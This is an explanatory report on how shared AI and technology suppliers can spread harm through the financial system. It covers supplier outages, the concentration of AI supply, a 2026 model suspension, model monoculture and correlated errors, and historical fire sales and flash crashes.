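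Users also gave priority to larger payments later in the day, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. The value that users sent on the first day fell by 46 per cent, or by 51 per cent if only payments within normal hours are counted. The extra hours did not reduce the fall in the number of payments, which suggests that staff used the evening for a few large ones. By the last day, the supplier had probably restored service to 38 per cent of users. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that this cut the disruption to Fedwire that day from 0.33 to 0.12 per cent.

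The attack was a common cause of harm to the banks that used the supplier, and the harm then spread through payments to banks that had never used it. Banks rely on incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones. About 60 per cent of receiving banks normally got some of their money from users, and the average share for these banks was 15 per cent. A bank whose share was one percentage point higher received about 0.7 per cent less on the first day. Small banks without other arrangements became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones borrowed from other lenders, and the biggest drew on their reserves.

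The disruption mostly stopped there. The non-users' own payments fell during business hours on the first day, but they caught up enough in the evening that the remaining drop was just short of statistical significance. The evidence on whether larger banks coped better is less settled. The 2023 version of the paper found that large users were no better than small ones at sending payments during the disruption. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, reports that large banks performed better.

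No user limited the damage by switching to a second supplier, because such services are expensive and work differently from one another, which made keeping two impractical. The banks kept going by using simpler ways to do the same task. Several banks and brokers did the same in January 2023, when an attack on the software company ION Trading UK forced them to process trades by hand, as Kotidis and Schreft note. Neither case involved an AI failure, and AI may be harder to replace in this way. A clerk can dictate one large payment over the telephone, but no bank has enough clerks to replace a model that screens a million payments a day.

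### How concentrated AI supply is

The supplier in that study served a small part of the payment system. Whether an AI supplier could do more harm depends partly on how many firms use it. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers. In the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) found that institutions can face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, and called for better data on AI use, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, though that figure doesn't show how many rely on the same suppliers.

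Britain has more detailed numbers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth such survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of reported cloud relationships. The top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of model relationships, and the top three data providers for 33 per cent of data relationships. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) notes that the share for models was up from 18 per cent in 2022.

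Outside suppliers also have a growing role in important work. In 2026 they provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that British firms reported. Among the systems that firms considered highly material, their share was 53 per cent, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24 per cent had deep knowledge of outside systems. The UK Treasury has named four cloud providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, which regulators may oversee directly because their failure could harm the whole sector.

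The Cambridge survey, published in April 2026, instead asked firms which suppliers they use. About 340 financial firms around the world answered, and each could name several. Traditional institutions here include established banks and insurers, while fintechs are newer companies that offer financial services through technology.

| Supplier | All financial firms | Traditional institutions | Fintechs |
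|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (models) | 76% | 64% | 85% |
| Google (models) | 57% | 47% | 64% |
| Anthropic (models) | 35% | 24% | 42% |
| Amazon (cloud) | 46% | 29% | 57% |
| Microsoft (cloud) | 29% | 43% | 19% |
| Google (cloud) | 24% | 19% | 28% |

An Amazon outage would therefore reach more of the fintechs in the survey, and a Microsoft outage more of the traditional institutions. Many firms use several model suppliers. Among firms that use any foundation model, the survey answers add up to an average of nearly three of the ten listed developers per firm. That could make switching easier, but only if a firm has tested a second model for the same job. For example, a bank that uses OpenAI only for customer service and Anthropic only for writing code has no backup for either task.

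The British and Cambridge figures measure different things, and neither measures the share of a sector that would stop if one supplier failed. If twelve banks each use the same three large clouds and one small local one, the top three have 75 per cent of the supplier relationships. When one of those three fails, all twelve banks lose a supplier but still have three others. If each bank instead uses only one large cloud, with four banks on each, the top three have 100 per cent of the relationships. One failure then stops only four banks, which have no alternative. The second market looks more concentrated, although a single failure affects fewer firms.

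The surveys also have limited coverage. The British survey had 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered the detailed questions on AI agents, and the regulators warned against close comparisons between years. According to Wraight, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 per cent of those reported, so shares of systems mainly describe a few heavy users. More than half of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey are fintechs, and the survey gives a small start-up the same weight as a large bank. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cautions that market shares will have changed since firms answered.

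Firms are also unlikely to name suppliers they don't know about. An insurer may name the company that sells its claims software without knowing whose model the software uses. Regulators often lack this information too. The Cambridge Centre found that only a fraction of them collect data on dependence on outside AI, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

The evidence is thinner for insurers and airlines. Tech Monitor reported that 95 per cent of insurers in the 2024 British survey used AI, more than any other group, but the survey's published supplier shares combine insurers with banks and other firms. No comparable survey of airlines' AI suppliers appears to exist. It took the CrowdStrike failure to reveal which airlines depended on that one security company.

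Incident counts are a rough check on whether dependence leads to harm. Of 3,383 major incidents recorded in 2025, nearly a third stemmed from a third party, and a third had effects across borders, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. The count covers all kinds of technology, though, and its third parties include other financial institutions as well as technology suppliers.

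### Nineteen days without two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered people outside the United States and foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models without warning for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

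The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Most customers therefore went without the models for 19 days.

Little is known about what firms did during the episode, so it reveals little about how easily they can replace one AI model with another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), advised businesses to examine how deeply they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep operating. Patience (2026), in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*, argued that the shutdown had turned a theoretical supply risk into a real one for companies whose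 daily work depends on models they can access only through a supplier. Both describe what firms should worry about, but no bank, insurer or airline appears to have said publicly whether it switched to another model, returned to an older one or stopped the work.

That silence might mean that switching was easy or, equally, that hardly anyone had to switch. Fable had become widely available only that week, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so few firms could have built important systems on it. Those that had tried it could presumably go back to what they had used before.

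The way financial firms used AI would also have limited the damage. In the British survey four months later, 80 per cent of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, but mostly for office productivity and writing code. A bank that loses a coding assistant can still process its customers' payments, though its programmers work more slowly. For each of several sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or initiating payments, no more than 9 per cent of firms used agents or planned to within a year.

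The shutdown shows that a supplier with working technology can withdraw its product worldwide on the day it receives a government order. A European bank that kept a second American model in reserve would have been safe this time, but a broader order could have removed both. The ESRB warns that the concentration of AI development outside the EU increases the risk to Europe's financial system. For some firms, open-weight models are a partial alternative, because firms can download them and run them on their own computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models, had users at 15 per cent of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey. A supplier can't remotely switch off a copy that a bank runs itself, but the bank needs the computers and staff to run it.

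A harder test would be the sudden loss of a model that many banks had used for a year to screen payments or assess claims. Each bank might sensibly plan to move to the same rival supplier, but nobody knows whether that supplier could accept them all on the same day.

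## The same model making the same mistake at many firms

A shared AI model can harm many firms without going offline. Suppose several banks rent a lending model that underestimates how often people with seasonal jobs repay. The banks will all turn away the same good customers. This is an example of model monoculture, in which many firms make decisions with the same AI model or with models that make the same mistakes. Banks that buy from different suppliers can therefore still be in a monoculture.

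A bank whose rivals use different models may discover a fault in its own by comparing results. If the rivals lend profitably to seasonal workers, someone at the bank may ask why its model rejects such applicants. When all the banks use the same model, their results look alike, so the comparison suggests that nothing is wrong.

### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose N lenders each estimate the value of the same kind of house, some too high and others too low. Let σ² be the variance of one lender's error, which is the average squared error when errors average zero. Its square root, σ, is the size of a typical error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two lenders' errors, which runs from 0 to 1.

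To find the lenders' average error, add up the N errors and divide by N. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each lender and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of lenders. Dividing by N² gives:

Variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from mistakes particular to each lender. It shrinks as N grows, because one lender's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. The part ρσ² comes from mistakes the lenders share, and it stays the same however many lenders there are. The table gives the typical size of the average error when a single lender's typical error is $10,000.

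| Lenders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $3,160 | $5,290 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $4,560 | $7,770 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $320 | $4,480 | $7,750 | $10,000 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from ten lenders to a thousand reduces the typical size of their average error by only $250. No lender can see this in its own results, because its typical error is $10,000 in every column. The correlation matters to those who depend on the lenders as a group, such as a regulator or a fund that buys mortgages from all of them. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share. If each model values houses $3,000 too high on average, that amount is added to the average error, and adding lenders doesn't reduce it.

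### An applicant whom every lender rejects

Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 20. Among a million good applicants who each try every lender, 50,000 would be rejected by all ten if the lenders shared a model, but almost certainly nobody would be if the mistakes were independent.

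The lenders make 500,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. When their models are independent, the rejections are spread across about 400,000 people, who can get a loan elsewhere. The shared model rejects the same 50,000 people ten times each.

Lenders that rent the same model rarely use it in the same way. They tune it on their own customers' data, set their own thresholds and have staff review some of the refusals. Even a little independent judgement makes it much less likely that they will all refuse the same good applicant. If staff at each of ten lenders independently overturn 30 per cent of wrongful rejections, the chance that all ten refuse a good applicant falls from 5 per cent to 0.14 per cent. But if the reviewers all see the same low score and defer to it, the chance stays much closer to 5 per cent.

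When lenders set different thresholds, this helps only people whose scores are near those thresholds. Suppose the model gives a credit score of 650 to someone who deserves 700. A lender that requires 640 will accept this person, but one that requires 680 won't. If the model gives the same person 400, both lenders will reject them.

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that a shared model need not shut out more people. In their main example, ten firms use the same ranking and each hires one person. The first firm takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up, and so on. Ten people get jobs whether or not the firms share a ranking, though they may be different people. Hedden and Raghavan think lending is similar because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. In the example above, independent lenders approve 50,000 more people than lenders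 with a shared model, and they would need the money to lend to them.

This argument works for a bank that lends down its ranked list of applicants until the money runs out. But a bank usually also refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above some limit, even if it has money left. A shared mistake then shuts out more people. Consumer lenders rely heavily on such limits, so the hiring comparison probably understates the harm in lending.

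### When a better model leaves firms worse off

A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

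The proof needs two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second. And the firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though both firms would have hired better people on average by using their own human evaluators.

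If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluator. When the firm hires second, its evaluator gives it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, whereas the algorithm gives it the runner-up on the list its rival has already used. If the algorithm is more accurate, by just enough to make the firm indifferent between the two, the firm does as well with the algorithm as with its own evaluator. But it would do better still if its rival also used a human evaluator, because the rival would then leave better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore worse off using the algorithm than if neither did. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly better still, even though each firm then strictly prefers it. The loss disappears once the algorithm is much better.

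The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In an example with three candidates, total quality is about 4 per cent lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also has exceptions. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using its rival's ranking.

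Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the harm in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the firms together still get at least half of the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Losing half would still be serious, but the losses in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 examples are far smaller.

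The most doubtful assumption is that human evaluators make mistakes independently. Hedden and Raghavan call this implausible, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that made the assumption. They point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents. Firms lose less by sharing a model when their separate judgements already coincide.

The variance formula gives a rough idea of how accurate a shared model must be to match several separate ones. If the errors of ten house-valuation models have a correlation of 0.6, the average of those errors is typically $8,000. A single shared model with a typical error of $7,000 would be an improvement for each lender and for the ten together. If the ten models' errors were independent, the shared model's typical error would have to be below about $3,200 to do as well for the group.

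A shared model can make fewer errors in total and still leave some people worse off. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good applicants instead of 5 per cent, the ten lenders make 200,000 wrongful rejections instead of 500,000. But 20,000 people get no loan from any of them, compared with practically none if the lenders had kept independent models.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the two approaches in one shared model that averages the firms' separate estimates. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, this pooled model chose the best people, separate models did almost as well, and an ordinary shared model did worse. But they doubt pooling is practical, because someone would have to build all the separate models first.

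The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it can keep firms from discovering their mistakes. A lender that never lends to seasonal workers never learns whether they would have repaid. If ten lenders have separate models, one may lend to a few and find out. They prove that when everyone picks the option that looks best, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the best option than people in separate groups, over a long enough period. Firms can prevent this by experimenting on purpose, as large online platforms do, but a lender that approves doubtful applicants to learn from them has to accept some extra defaults.

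### How alike language models' mistakes are

The more alike firms' separate models already are, the less the firms lose by sharing one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. These rates are not values of ρ, because they leave out every question that at least one of the two models answered correctly. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

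Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that rank CVs with language models and interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the applicants the models excluded may have been unsuitable for the job.

Later work measured error correlation directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on standard questions and a harder set.

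| Source | Task | Error correlation, same model or provider | Error correlation, different models or providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | not reported | 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough estimates, main data set | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
| Chen | Standard questions | 0.53 (same provider) | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 (same provider) | 0.38 |

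Under the variance formula, the average of N models with correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models. The estimation study found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. At that correlation, 30 models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models could be equivalent to more than 1.7.

Buying from different suppliers therefore helps only a little against shared mistakes. If lending models were as correlated as the models Chen tested on standard questions, ten models from one provider would be equivalent to 1.7 independent models, and ten from different providers to 1.9. Buying from different suppliers protects much better against outages, because one company's service usually keeps running when another's fails.

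Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. As models improve, lenders may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Accuracy can still matter more than variety. In the hiring simulation, employers that used each company's latest model made the best hires, judged by human ratings of the candidates, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

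Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that how differently two models construct their text is a better guide than the supplier's name to whether they tend to fail together. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and an error in the answer key would make every good model appear to fail. Still, the result means that even an accurate value of ρ would not be enough to work out how many people all ten lenders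 reject.

### What is known about banks

None of these studies tested lenders' models on real loan applications. Many lenders use statistical models trained on repayment records, not general language models. These models' mistakes could be more alike because lenders draw on similar credit records, or less alike because each bank has different customers. The concern is older than language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of judging credit failed when economic conditions changed.

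*The Innovation Tax* concludes that the largest American banks are already "algorithmically coupled", meaning that similar AI systems have made their decisions correlated. It bases this on an estimate of how a bank's profits changed as more of its peers mentioned AI. The study treated banks with similar total assets as connected, and counted a bank as using AI in any quarter in which its regulatory filings contained terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", or vaguer ones such as "digital transformation". It did not measure the banks' decisions or identify their suppliers.

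Profits rose, especially at the largest quarter of banks. The estimates imply that a large bank's return on equity would rise by about 3.1 percentage points, not counting any feedback between banks, if all its peers went from not mentioning AI to mentioning it. The effect was close to zero for the other banks.

The study attributes this mainly to banks learning from one another and to a growing market for AI staff and products. Banks could benefit in these ways while using different models, so the study is assuming that correlated profits imply correlated decisions. Its equation for coupling includes the overlap between two banks' AI suppliers, but the study had no data on that overlap, and it describes banks' reliance on similar models as "not directly observable in our data".

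Large banks' profits can also rise together for reasons unrelated to AI. The statistical model accounts for events that affect all banks equally in a given quarter, but a boom in company mergers, for example, mostly benefits large banks. The study also reports the same number of observations, 24,270, for the large banks, the small banks and the full sample, which is hard to reconcile with splitting the sample in two. A direct test would be to give the same loan applications to several banks' models and count how often they make the same mistake.

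*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee, instead derives mathematically what would happen if many AI agents shared a foundation model. The average loss in the worst cases would have a minimum that doesn't fall as agents are added. This minimum is the counterpart of ρσ² for extreme losses. Separating the agents into isolated groups makes it harder for trouble to spread between groups, but it doesn't lower the minimum, because the groups still share the model. If agents also defer to one another's judgement, the minimum rises. Sharing a model also attracts attackers, since a method that works against one agent may work against all of them with little extra effort.

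These results follow from the assumption that the agents share a fault, and the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the main open problem is fitting them to real data. The theory gives a reason not to count copies of a model as backups for one another, but a regulator can't use it to determine how large the shared risk is at actual banks.

### nH Predict and two American health insurers

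The best-known dispute over one model at several insurers concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. The insurer UnitedHealth has owned the program's developer, naviHealth, since 2020, and a rival insurer, Humana, also used the program. In 2023 the two companies covered nearly half the members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people.

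Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 and Humana a month later. They allege that the insurers used the program's estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs put the program's error rate at 90 per cent, because patients won more than nine in ten appeals. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal.

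The appeals can't establish a 90 per cent error rate. If 100,000 patients received denials, about 200 would appeal and more than 180 would win, but nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 cases. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. Because so few patients appeal, many wrongful denials could also go uncorrected.

UnitedHealth says the program helps staff and families plan care and does not decide what the insurer covers. Humana says doctors make its decisions to deny care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The judge ruled on which claims the law allowed, not on whether the program was inaccurate or had replaced doctors' judgement.

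After examining the insurers' own records, a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The figures don't establish that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong.

If the allegations are true, similar patients at both companies would lose care, but unlike in the lending example, nobody would be refused by both, because a patient has one insurer at a time. A lender that rejects good customers loses their business, but an insurer that wrongly refuses care saves money unless the patient appeals, so its accounts would show little sign of the mistake.

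Using the same program also does not prove that the two insurers made the same errors. Each had its own staff and procedures, and one could have overruled the program's estimates more often than the other. To find out, someone would have to compare the two companies' decisions for patients with similar medical needs.

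## Similar reactions that push markets in one direction

Firms that own the same assets can harm one another through a fire sale even if they share no supplier, model or contract.

### How selling spreads through prices

Many funds have to sell when prices fall because they invest borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and a $400 million loan. Its lender allows it no more than $5 of shares for each $1 of its own. If prices fall by 5 per cent, the fund loses $25 million. With the $75 million it has left, it can hold only $375 million of shares, but it still has $475 million. It has to sell $100 million of them even if its manager thinks they are now cheap. Funds without loans may sell because of an internal limit on losses, or because a program reduces risk whenever prices become erratic.

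Now suppose ten funds own the same shares, and each fund that sells lowers the price by another 0.5 per cent of its starting level. Bad news lowers the price by 5 per cent. If all ten funds sell when the price has fallen 5 per cent, their sales bring the total fall to 10 per cent. If their thresholds for selling instead run from 5 to 14 per cent in one-point steps, only one fund sells. The fall stops at 5.5 per cent because the next fund won't sell until it reaches 6 per cent.

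The table gives the final fall for four sizes of initial fall. In the last column, buyers are scarcer, so each fund's sale lowers the price by a full point.

| Initial fall | Same threshold (5%), 0.5 points per sale | Thresholds from 5% to 14%, 0.5 points per sale | Thresholds from 5% to 14%, 1 point per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 7% | 12% | 9.5% | 17% |
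| 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Having different selling thresholds helps most when the initial fall in price is small. In a group of ten funds, a 7 per cent fall makes three sell immediately, and their sales cause two more to sell. After a 10 per cent fall, all ten sell, as they would with identical thresholds. Different thresholds also fail to prevent all ten from selling when buyers are scarce. If each sale lowers the price by a full percentage point, it triggers the next fund's sale, until every fund has sold.

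A fund that tested its own selling rule would conclude that the rule lowers prices by half a point, because the test would leave out the other nine funds. The example leaves out investors with spare cash who would buy the shares as a bargain after a 7 per cent fall. How far real prices fall depends largely on how soon such buyers appear.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses while the overall stock market looked calm. These funds used statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (selling borrowed shares and buying them back later). Because the two sides were about equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should have made little difference to the funds. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month so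 far.

The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy similar to theirs. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. It lost 1.2 per cent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8 per cent on Wednesday and 2.9 per cent on Thursday, compared with a typical daily movement of about half a per cent the year before. On Friday it gained 5.9 per cent. Real funds had magnified their losses by borrowing, and many missed part of the recovery because they had cut their positions by Friday.

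Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell a portfolio of this kind very quickly. The seller may have needed cash because of losses on mortgage investments unrelated to the shares. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their price, and buys back the shares it has sold short, which raises theirs. Any fund with similar positions then loses on both. Several of those funds had rules requiring them to reduce their positions after a loss, and their trades moved prices further in the same direction.

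The rapid recovery is the best evidence for this explanation. If the models had been wrong about which companies were worth owning, prices would have been unlikely to recover on Friday. Khandani and Lo conclude that the sudden sale contributed more to the losses than any faulty algorithm did, and that the funds whose holdings most resembled the seller's lost the most.

Khandani and Lo ran the same simulation for August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. Funds that traded bonds had to sell at a loss then too, but the simulated share strategy made money on most days that month. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money was invested in share strategies like this one, and the funds using them borrowed less. By 2007, trouble in mortgages could force a sale of shares, and enough other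 funds held the same shares for the sale to hurt them.

Khandani and Lo (2008) returned to the question with records of about 805 million trades. They found signs that funds had begun to close these portfolios in July, several weeks before the large losses. One burst of selling appears to have lasted from 10.45 to 11.30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Khandani and Lo also simulated market making and found that it lost money that week, which suggests that some market makers withdrew from 8 August, when sellers most needed buyers.

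All of this evidence is indirect, and both papers warn readers to be sceptical. Nobody has publicly established who sold first. In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even the firms involved may not have understood the wider situation. No fund could see how many others held the same shares.

### 6 May 2010

Prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, described investors as nervous about economic news from Europe and wrote that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An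 E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A Reuters report carried by NBC5 identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

The company's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CFTC and SEC staff describe what happened next in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the contracts at first, then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because the selling program followed volume, this trading let it sell faster even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

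By 2.45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

Other traders had already spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the shares in the index. The Dow Jones average of 30 large companies fell by 5.5 per cent in five minutes and by 2.47 p.m. was 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, according to testimony by the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010). Some shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, noted that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, orders went to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent. Between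 2.40 and 3 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40 p.m. Many were small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell. By 3.08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders and found that the relationship between price changes and what these accounts bought or sold was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The programs traded as they usually did, which included holding very few contracts. Together, high-frequency traders and slower market makers never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold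 about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

An AI agent could behave on the worst day exactly as it did in tests on ordinary days and still fail to help, if everyone had come to depend on it to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues note that no firm in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep trading.

People still disagree about what triggered the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which put less pressure on the price than orders that accept whatever buyers offer. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later analysis by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that the program's orders were split evenly between the two kinds. Other researchers found warning signs in the pattern of trading hours earlier. In 2015 the US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that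 he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit". All of these accounts are consistent with the finding that buyers almost disappeared, which turned one company's sale into a fall across the market.

### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down, and the trader overrode every warning the system allowed them to. Limits that nobody could override stopped $255 billion of the order.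 The other $189 billion went to a program that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day.

Further controls suspended most of that while the program was running. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close, but it recovered within minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

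Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the total size of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013. The team that normally watched for such problems was on leave. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts, and another team's software filtered out all but eight of 234 notices of suspended orders. The team using that software emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. During the sales, people at Citigroup were checking news services to find out why prices were falling.

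A person made this mistake, and a program with fixed rules, not an AI model, carried out the order. But if Citigroup could not tell that its own order was in the market, other firms had even less chance of knowing that the fall was an accident. An AI system that treats a sudden 4 per cent fall as news could have sold in response.

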